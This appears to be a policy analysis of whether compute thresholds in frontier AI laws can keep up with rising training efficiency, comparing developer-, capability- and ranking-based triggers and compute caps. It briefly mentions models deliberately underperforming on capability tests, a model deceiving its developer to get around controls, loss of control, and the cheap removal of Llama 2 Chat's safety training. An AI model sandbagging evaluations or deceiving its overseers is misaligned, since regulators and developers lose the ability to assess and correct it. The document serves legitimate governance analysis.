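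The leader's extra compute must also keep improving its models. Sastry and colleagues say that the most capable models are likely to come from a small number of developers "as long as scaling continues to pay dividends". Pilz and colleagues describe how other developers catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has little left to gain. If a dangerous capability lies below such a ceiling, the leader may still reach it first but will soon lose its advantage. If capability comes to depend mostly on techniques that need little compute, there is no reason to expect the developer that spends the most on compute to be first.

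Some specialized models may already be in that position. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, outperformed people at its task using fewer than 10^23 operations. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules could be ineffective against a small specialized model capable of serious harm. So the argument applies mainly to general-purpose models.

A developer's lead doesn't help officials if the rule doesn't cover that developer. If the leader in the example could have afforded only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would still have been ahead of everyone else, and after one doubling of efficiency it could have built the dangerous model without crossing the American threshold. The EU's lower threshold would have covered it. A leader with less than $500 million in revenue would give the three states only a limited report. The leader might also be in a country where neither the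 EU nor any American state can enforce its rules, a problem that Heim and Koessler leave for further research.

The last condition, that somebody uses the warning, is the easiest to overlook. The leader first has to notice what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after the public has access to the model. The leader then has to tell officials, who have to act on what they learn. They might restrict laboratory equipment or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. The leader's stronger models might also help by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

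The value of the leader's continued advantage depends on the danger. Sastry and colleagues ask whether relative or absolute capability matters more. In computer security, a defender with a better model may well stay ahead. In biology, Pilz and colleagues suspect that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. In that case, an entrant that reaches the dangerous level five years after the leader can do nearly as much damage as the leader could have, unless officials have spent those years on other defences.

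The warning period also ends if the leader publishes its model's parameters or lets someone steal them, because others can then use the model without training their own. Safety training offers little protection. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed it from Meta's openly released Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. A compute threshold could correctly identify such a model before release and still leave officials almost no time to prepare.

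Heim and his co-authors see the period before a capability spreads as time to prepare, while Barnett (2026), in the MIRI paper *The Closing Window*, sees it as time that governments are losing. Barnett argues that better algorithms, the spread of hardware and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could eventually make it impossible for governments to restrain AI development, and that they may not be able to tell when they have passed that point. The example shows one reason why they may not. Officials would know when the leader reached the dangerous capability, because its model was above the threshold. But they would get no notice of how close the entrant was, since none of the four laws requires a developer to report its compute total just because it is approaching the threshold.

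## What could replace or supplement a compute threshold

Critics have proposed several ways to cover developers that train below a compute threshold. Some would regulate large AI developers whatever they train, and others would regulate any model that shows dangerous abilities in tests. A much more drastic proposal would ban training above the threshold and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Versions of all three ideas reached American legislators in 2026.

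### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the compute threshold with a developer-based trigger, which applies to a company based on its characteristics, such as how much it spends each year on AI research and development. A company that met the test would have duties for its AI work as a whole. Similarly, bank supervisors examine a large bank because of its size, without first having to show that a particular loan is dangerous.

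A spending test works best when the company changing how it builds models is one that officials already know. Suppose OpenAI found an architecture that matched today's leading models with a hundredth of their training compute. Its next model might need only about 10^25 FLOP, well below the American threshold. But OpenAI would still employ the same researchers and run the same data centres, so the test would still apply. It would also apply in Ball and Ramakrishnan's scenario, where a model discovers a series of increasingly efficient architectures, as long as this happens inside a large company.

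A spending test also gives developers less reason to dodge the rule. A developer would have to cut its research to get below the threshold, and few developers near the frontier would choose that.

At early-2025 prices, a research-spending threshold of $500 million would cover companies of roughly the same size as the American compute threshold does. Unlike the compute threshold, it would not extend to smaller companies as chips get cheaper. That would spare start-ups some paperwork, but a company could train a more powerful model every year while staying below the spending threshold.

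Those companies are the main weakness of the proposal. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to 10^24 FLOP, the training run would cost a few million euros at the same prices. A few researchers who left a large lab knowing the method could pay for that with an early round of investment. They would have little revenue and few staff, and no regulator would have reason to know about them. The rule would apply to them only after they had grown, and by then their model might have been public for a year.

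A wider set of criteria would catch some of these companies sooner. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists six:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI making up a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
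- training compute above 10^26 FLOP
- more than 500 employees working on AI

The criterion for money raised would cover a rich start-up with nothing to sell, which escapes most of the duties in the current state laws, but it would miss a start-up that needs only a few million. The initiative also requires that the developer have systems with frontier capabilities, presumably because a carmaker working on self-driving could otherwise meet several of the criteria. That requirement means someone has to establish what the company's models can do.

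A bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would use a ranking instead of a compute threshold to decide which labs it covers. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would apply to the five labs "moving fastest", according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), though Becker did not name them. The labs would have to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much compute goes to safety work and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would check the reports.

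A top-five rule never needs a new threshold when technology changes. Much depends on how the state would rank the labs, but Focal News does not report a method. If officials ranked them by compute, an unusually efficient lab could come sixth and escape the rule. Ranking them by test results would require testing labs outside the five, but the monthly reports would come only from labs already on the list. Any method needs good information about the sixth and seventh labs, which current laws do not collect.

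A top-five rule would also have left out seven of the 12 developers with a publicly disclosed model at or above the EU's threshold by June 2025. This may be reasonable for Becker's purpose, which is to slow down the leaders, but it would be a poor way to find every developer with a dangerous model, because the sixth lab may be only a few months behind the fifth.

### Regulating what a model can do

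A capability-based trigger applies to a model because of what it can do in tests, regardless of how its developer built it. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, define covered models by their capabilities. CAISI would consult industry, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the dangers that frontier AI laws address, and update it regularly.

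The think tank mainly objects that a compute threshold may subject two models with identical capabilities to different rules. Besides distillation, it mentions quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. Both can produce a cheaper model that behaves much like the original. Distillation is probably the bigger gap in the state laws. Those laws count later modifications together with the original training, so a pruned model arguably keeps the original's compute total, whereas a distilled model is a new model with its own total.

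In the best case, a capability test works equally well for all three routes. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen fails the test whether it was trained with 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, whether it is a transformer or something new, and whether its developer is well known or obscure.

However, the Center wants a definition based on danger that also keeps the category to a "relatively small number" of models. It can have both only while few models are dangerous. If a dangerous capability became common, a definition based on danger would cover hundreds of models, and one that kept the category small would leave most of them out. The Center for Data Innovation praises the EU for defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but that approach has the same problem. It could exclude a model that can help make a weapon once newer models can do more, even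 though the older model is still as dangerous.

#### Somebody has to test the model first

The more basic difficulty is circularity. A capability-based law applies only to models with a certain ability, but finding out whether a model has that ability requires testing, which is one of the main duties such a law imposes. A developer who doesn't know that the law applies has no duty to run the test that would show that it does.

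ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) raised a version of this objection to an early draft of SB 1047. The draft let a developer avoid the heavier duties by certifying that its model would perform worse than models the bill already treated as safe. But the developer had to decide this before training, when it could only predict the model's performance. The objection is also a serious problem for the 2026 proposal from the Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organization is ITIF. A definition written by CAISI would be easier to apply after training, but a developer still could not use it to determine in advance whether its next model would be covered.

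The same problem affects proposals to copy the way governments classify other hazards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies set AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards at each level. The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. But a laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling before work begins, while an AI developer does not know what a new model can do until it has trained and tested the model, and may not know even then.

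Regulators could treat every new model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, much as laboratories handle unidentified samples cautiously until they know more. Applied to everyone, this rule would burden every student who adapts a small open model. If it applied only to models likely to be dangerous, officials would need a way to identify them before testing, and the obvious candidate is training compute. Heim and Koessler arrive at compute as a first filter through this reasoning.

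A government body could also test every notable model itself as it comes out. That would avoid the circularity for published models, and it is probably the best available defence against an unknown developer who releases a model openly. It would miss models that developers use only internally. For models whose parameters anyone can download, the results would come too late, since thousands of people may already have copies.

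Capability tests can miss a dangerous model if its developer made it do badly on purpose or if its users later give it better tools. Evaluators also test only for the dangers they have thought of. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reject capability tests as the main trigger for regulation because they want a rule that also covers unknown ways for a model to fail.

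#### Banning the early signs

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also outlaw systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. These are meant to appear before superintelligence does, so that the law applies while people can still control the system.

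Basing a ban on precursor traits makes sense in terms of timing, because a test for superintelligence would be useless if the model that passed it could resist its developer. But officials still have to find these traits by testing a model that already exists, and they have to choose traits that appear before superintelligence does. If the traits are too broad, the ban will cover ordinary products, and an article in *Reason* in November 2026 argued that it would criminalize today's AI. If they are too narrow, a system built in a new way might reach superintelligence without showing them, since any list has to draw on how current models have developed.

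#### Letting tests move the threshold

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a way to use capability tests that avoids much of the circularity. They would keep compute as the trigger and use a broad set of tests to decide when to lower the threshold. Whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model had needed, officials would lower the threshold to match, leaving a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

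Suppose officials set the threshold T at 10^26 FLOP, and tests later show that a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP matches the performance they had in mind. This is evidence that C, the compute the danger requires, has fallen, so officials would lower T to 2 × 10^25 FLOP or below. With a margin of a factor of two, they would lower it to 10^25 FLOP.

Adjusting the threshold this way would handle drift well if officials acted quickly. It would miss the first model in a sudden jump in efficiency, because the threshold can't move until that model exists and somebody learns its compute total and test results. Broad tests may also mislead, since Hooker's evidence on rare material suggests that small models might catch up on general tests long before they catch up on expert knowledge of weapons. The threshold would then fall too early and cover many harmless models, though for a first filter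 this is better than missing dangerous ones.

### Capping compute and restricting research

All of these proposals try to find dangerous models as C falls. In the MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett describes a plan that would also try to stop C from falling. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory onwards. They would also restrict research that undermines the cap by making general-purpose AI more capable or by making it easier to spread one training run over many small clusters. Each country would let others check its compliance.

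The reason for restricting research is that a fixed cap would become less effective as training methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model needed 10^26 FLOP when MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 took effect, developers could train it within the cap after about four years at the slowest rate, or just over a year at the fastest. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters. Eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train such a model, and governments could not monitor every card.

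Barnett wants to prevent dangerous models from being created because they are much harder to control afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. If a government deleted a dangerous model, it could not easily prove to a rival that no copies remained.

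The plan works best against steady improvement in published methods, which is what most reliably makes an ordinary threshold less effective. It would also slow the search for new architectures, but if somebody found one anyway, the plan would fail badly. Barnett rates both continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse, and writes that a dramatically more efficient paradigm could make the whole approach obsolete. People working in secret or in a country outside the agreement would be the most likely to find one, because everyone else would have stopped looking.

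#### What it would cost

Barnett hopes for narrow restrictions that leave most uses of AI alone, but does not work out their exact scope, which would be hard to define. A better method for adjusting a network's parameters helps a hospital training a program to read scans as much as it helps a frontier lab. Universities and small companies also need efficient training to afford to build models at all. A compute threshold spares these developers, so the plan would shift much of the burden onto the people existing laws try to protect. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would also almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge.

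Restricting a field of science is easier to justify if one thinks, as MIRI does, that advanced AI could kill everyone. It is out of proportion to laws like California's that mostly require disclosure.

#### How hard it would be to enforce

The compute cap is the easier half to enforce, because chips are physical and few factories make them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe several tools for a global pause, including limits built into chips, licences that a chip needs to keep working, and a register of who owns which chips. They note that some proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, for example at 10^20 operations per second. At 40% efficiency, such a cluster would perform 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about a month, so a speed cap has to be paired with some control over how long a run lasts.

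Ideas are much harder to monitor. Barnett suggests that governments could track leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and a state that bars inspectors from its military data centres is very unlikely to open its classified research programmes to them. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will achieve much less.

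The cap and the research limits also depend on each other. If researchers learn to split training over many permitted clusters, the cap fails even though training still uses as much compute in total. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but a competent developer might disguise the transfers.

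California legislators have already proposed milder limits on research. Becker's bill would cap the share of a lab's compute that goes to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and would make labs wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would adjust both limits every quarter. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a separate bill from Senator Jerry McNerney that would pause all development of self-improving AI.

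A limit on self-improvement would be less disruptive than Barnett's plan, since human researchers could carry on as before. It targets the process that could produce an efficient architecture fastest. But if the limit is a share of compute, a lab that doubled its data centres could also double its self-improvement work. Officials would have to decide which computations count, and many experiments could pass as either safety work or capability work. A cap that applied only to the five leading labs would also leave other labs free to automate their research.

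### What the bills in Congress would cover

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations, and all would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
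- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally.

Discussion so far has focused much more on these powers than on which models the bills would cover. Hashim and colleagues do not compare the definitions. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say it targets "frontier" AI and promise a law "built to adapt as the technology changes", but the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no compute figure, capability test or company size. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act sorted developers into tiers. It would have created a public register of those in the "large" tier and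 above, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill.

The Great American AI Act, a different draft, has the most definite federal text on this point. The Center for Data Innovation notes that it copies California's definition and its 10^26 threshold. Anthropic has proposed a lower federal threshold of 10^25.

The definition matters more in these bills than in the state laws because the bills grant much greater powers. A developer that wrongly thinks it is exempt from California's law fails to file some documents, while one that makes the same mistake under the MONITOR Act could release a model that needed a licence. A strict law therefore needs a test that developers can apply to themselves in advance, which favours compute or company size over capability.

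Incident reporting, as in the FRONTIER Act, is another way to learn about unexpected dangers. The earlier version of the act required developers to report when someone gained unauthorized access to a model's parameters, a model deceived its developer to get around controls, or the developer lost control of a model, even if no harm followed. Such reports could reveal a danger that no evaluator had thought to test for, but they would come only from developers who knew the law applied to them.

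The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards controlling the pace of research. It would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. If training efficiency doubles every nine months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a quarter over those 18 months, so a threshold that was right when Congress voted would be four times too high when it took effect.

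### Combining the tests

Legislators can use more than one test, but it matters whether they join the tests with "and" or "or". Under the state laws, the main duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so the revenue test exempts some developers that the compute test alone would cover. If meeting either test were enough, the law would cover OpenAI even if it trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold, and it would cover a start-up with no revenue that trained a very large model.

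Joining the tests with "or" would also cover more harmless models, including those of large companies that do nothing risky. That is tolerable if the first duty is only to notify officials and run some evaluations. This rule would still miss a small, unknown developer with an efficient new method, who would fall below every threshold a legislator could reasonably set in advance. Only a trigger based on capability could apply to such a developer, and it depends on somebody getting access to the model.

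| Rule | More efficient training | New method or architecture | Developer nobody was watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Misses followers' models once they need less compute than the threshold | Misses a model whose capability comes from little training compute | Covers a very large run, if officials learn of it |
| Developer-based trigger | Covers large companies however little compute they use, but not small followers | Covers a new method at a known company | Misses the developer until it has grown |
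| Capability-based trigger | Covers any model that somebody tests | Covers the model if the tests suit it and look for the right danger | Works only if somebody obtains and tests the model |
| Compute cap with research limits | Slows the fall in the compute needed, if governments can enforce the limits | Makes a discovery less likely, but a secret one could defeat the cap | Tracking chips can expose a large run, but probably not a small one |

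## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

A compute threshold works as long as it is below C, the least training compute with which anyone could produce a dangerous model. Measuring C would require testing many models of different sizes for weapons expertise, which none of the main studies does. They measure how fast the compute needed for more ordinary abilities is falling, and their estimates vary widely, with Barnett citing a range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year.

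### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same level of performance. If one model needed 10^25 FLOP and another gets the same score a year later with 10^24, efficiency has risen tenfold. Such pairs are rare because developers seldom build a new model just to match an old one, they keep most compute totals secret, and a benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right.

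Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, dealt with this by fitting a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's prediction error on standard collections of text, and started from a formula that relates this error to the size of the model and its training data:

prediction error ≈ A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues let N and D each grow by a fixed percentage a year, as if better methods made every parameter and token count for more. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates together give the growth in "effective compute", the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result.

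Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which other writers usually round to 3. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, such rates multiply to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this figure a naive extrapolation because no gain that large appears in their data. They also found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a much larger one.

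### Newer and faster estimates

The 2024 study covers only pretraining and stops in 2023. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, applied a simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most showed a fall by a factor of nearly 60. Taking other evidence into account, Scher guesses that the factor is 20 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 200.

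As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one used roughly a tenth of the older one's training compute and scored better.

Scher measures what he calls "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. He distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. Catch-up progress may well be faster, because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It is also the more relevant rate for a threshold, because it describes how C falls.

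Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess is now that the total training compute needed for a given capability, including the stages after pretraining, falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which he also worked on and included in his review, gives a factor of 6, 10 or 20 a year, depending on the method.

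### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Reasoning models arrived after the 2024 study's data ended, and Ho cites an estimate that early ones gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. They do this partly by using more compute to produce each answer (inference compute), which Scher's method doesn't count. That omission suits the present question because the laws don't count inference compute either, though it would be a flaw in a study of what AI costs to use.

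Estimates also differ greatly depending on whether they include distilled models, which learn from larger ones. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. The main *Rosetta Stone* estimate leaves out distilled models, while Scher includes them. Including them gives a faster rate, which is probably closer to the truth for the state laws because, unlike the EU's, they don't add the original model's compute to the distilled model's total.

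There is also little data. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. The figure is that large because xAI, which makes Grok, had used a lot of compute for the result it got. One of the scores in Scher's main analysis produced a fall of 30,000 times a year for a similar reason. When he left out Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, his weighted average dropped to 44 times a year but the median stayed at 16, so the median seems the safer figure. A critic who considered the method unreliable still forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year for one of the scores.

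Statistical models avoid these absurd results but need stronger assumptions. Ho's model assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. With updated data, the 2024 study's confidence interval has widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, a range that includes nearly every later estimate.

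The price of using a model of a given quality has fallen much faster than the compute needed to train one, by 9 to 900 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that the fall in price also reflects cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and the practice of spending extra compute on training to make a model cheaper to run. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that the compute needed falls by only about 1.6 times a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same. Developers can change both, so this figure is best read as a lower limit.

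A single rate may be misleading, because efficiency can rise quickly for one ability and hardly at all for another. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best scores developers could get from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models also held for newer ones, but in mathematics newer models kept exceeding them. None of these studies shows whether efficiency is rising quickly for expert knowledge of weapons.

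Ho's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year seems a reasonable working figure for general abilities, since it accounts for post-training and doesn't depend on a few unusual models. For dangerous abilities, it is little more than a guess.

### How long a threshold lasts

These rates are easy to convert into time. If the compute needed for a capability starts at C and falls by a factor g each year, it is C / g^t after t years. It has fallen by a factor F when g^t = F, so:

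t = ln F / ln g

| Fall per year | Source of the rate | Time to halve | Tenfold fall (10^26 to 10^25) | Hundredfold fall (10^26 to 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach, same data and model size | 18 months | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, pretraining, rounded | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Ho, best guess | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
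| 20 times | Scher, overall guess | 2.8 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 2 months | 6.7 months | 13.5 months |

This greatly weakens the most reassuring part of the case for thresholds. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, an entrant with a hundredth of the leader's compute could reproduce a dangerous capability in two years instead of five. A developer with half the leader's compute would need less than four months, which is hardly enough time for officials to pass a law.

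The rates may also be out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast also plausible. If efficiency gains alone came twice as fast, a rate of 3 times a year would become 9 times a year, because two years' worth of gains would arrive in one.

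### Steady gains or rare large ones

The formula and the statistical model in the 2024 study both assume that efficiency improves at a steady pace, so the model can't show whether the pace was steady. Ho and colleagues did test for a single change of pace, and saw a pronounced one only when they split the data at the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, though the true factor could be anywhere from 3 to 46.

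In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this by replacing individual components of a small modern transformer with older versions and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers, made training about 8 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted almost 22 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for innovations they didn't test, the total was less than 100 times, far below 22,000.

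Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that some innovations help much more in large training runs. When they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the advantage reached a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used, contributed a further factor of 3.7. The total gain the researchers could reconstruct was a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

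On this view, progress comes from rare, large innovations with long periods of minor refinement between them. But the evidence relies on a very large extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and the result for 2023 assumes the trend continues over another five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out post-training and everything since 2023. Ho notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by innovations that depend on scale.

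Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from replacing raw web text with carefully selected and artificially generated data. This would fit the uneven gains that Zhang and colleagues found, because developers can collect data for a particular skill. It would also be a problem for regulators, because a company with excellent training data on pathogens might greatly reduce the compute needed for a dangerous biology model without changing its score on any general benchmark.

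If efficiency gains come from many small improvements, the main problem is that a fixed threshold gradually becomes outdated, and officials can deal with this by measuring the trend and lowering the threshold on a schedule. Rare large innovations are more likely to surprise them. If efficiency grows by an average factor of 3 a year over five years, it could grow by a factor of 1.5 in each of the first four years and 48 in the fifth. A regulator who tracked the first four years and expected the same rate in the fifth would set the threshold about 30 times too high.

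Large developers benefit more than small ones when an algorithm's efficiency gains grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times more efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have. This supports the view that new capabilities will appear first among the leading developers, and it makes a hobbyist or university group less likely to produce a dangerous model.

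It offers much less protection just below the legal thresholds. A developer with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is working at a far larger scale than these experiments, and would get nearly all the benefit a developer with 10^26 FLOP gets. Officials would also have less warning, because an important innovation might look unimpressive in published small-scale tests and show its value only when a company tried it in a large run.

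### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

The most efficient developer, not the average one, determines how far the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), developers' own techniques can change the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of up to 61. Improvements shared across the industry reduced it by a factor of only 7.5 over the whole period the paper covers. The paper attributes most progress at the frontier to growth in compute, and finds that private know-how matters more for fitting existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. Those models are the most likely to fall below a compute threshold.

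Developers usually keep their compute totals secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some used considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. The state laws also count those stages.

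McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms. On the same day, Kaplan (2026) published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* showing how the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, a measure of prediction error, had fallen over time. The curve alone can't show whether the loss fell because of more compute or better methods. Combined with McCandlish's limit, it suggests that better methods accounted for much of the fall.

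McCandlish's statement is hard to reconcile with the common view that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, but it doesn't directly contradict it. EconoTimes describes that number as "associated with" leading models and doesn't attribute it to a developer's disclosure. McCandlish said "most" models, which leaves room for a few much larger ones. In a reply on the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest series, Fable and Mythos, is above 10^26 FLOP and that some of its Opus models are below. Other companies may also use more compute for similar results. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their figures.

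So the leading developers are less far above the American threshold than the 10^27 figure suggests. If a new capability needed 10^27 FLOP, officials would have a year at Ho's rate before anyone could reproduce it below 10^26. If it first appeared in one of the Claude models that McCandlish described, they would have no time, because that model would already be below the threshold. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained a model above the threshold, but the smaller model would not meet the states' definition of a frontier model.

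This doesn't prove that any of these models could help someone build a weapon. But McCandlish also said that relying only on the 10^26 threshold meant the rules didn't cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If he is right, the lack of coverage below the threshold has already mattered, in a case involving a developer that every regulator knew about.

The EU's threshold probably covers more of Anthropic's models, since McCandlish expects the 10^25 FLOP limit his company now favours to bring more of them under regulation. But it wouldn't do so for long if efficiency kept rising at Ho's rate, because a capability that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP in one of these models could be achieved with 10^25 a little over eight months later.

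## Whether new training methods and architectures break the link between compute and capability

Regulators can in principle keep up with steady efficiency gains by lowering the threshold. That might not be enough if a developer makes a model more capable with compute the law doesn't count, or with a method for which the amount of compute hardly matters.

Part of this shift has already happened. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more compute to produce an answer. It also found that more compute in initial training still helps.

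### Reinforcement learning

Developers produce reasoning models through reinforcement learning. The three state laws count the compute this takes, and so would a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's July 2026 text sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning doesn't help much when a small amount of it can greatly improve a model. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 1% for reinforcement learning, for a total of 5.05 × 10^25. If this brought the tenfold gain that Ho cites for early reasoning models, the model would perform on science and mathematics tests like one pretrained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is five times the American threshold, but the compute counted under the rule would be only about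 half the threshold.

This is a large step, but it probably doesn't permanently break the link between compute and capability. Once developers have made the gains that take little compute, further gains from reinforcement learning will require more, and that compute also counts under the law. If reinforcement learning grew to use as much compute as pretraining, the total in the example would reach 10^26. Compute would again be a fair guide to capability, though each operation would produce more capability than it did when legislators chose the figure.

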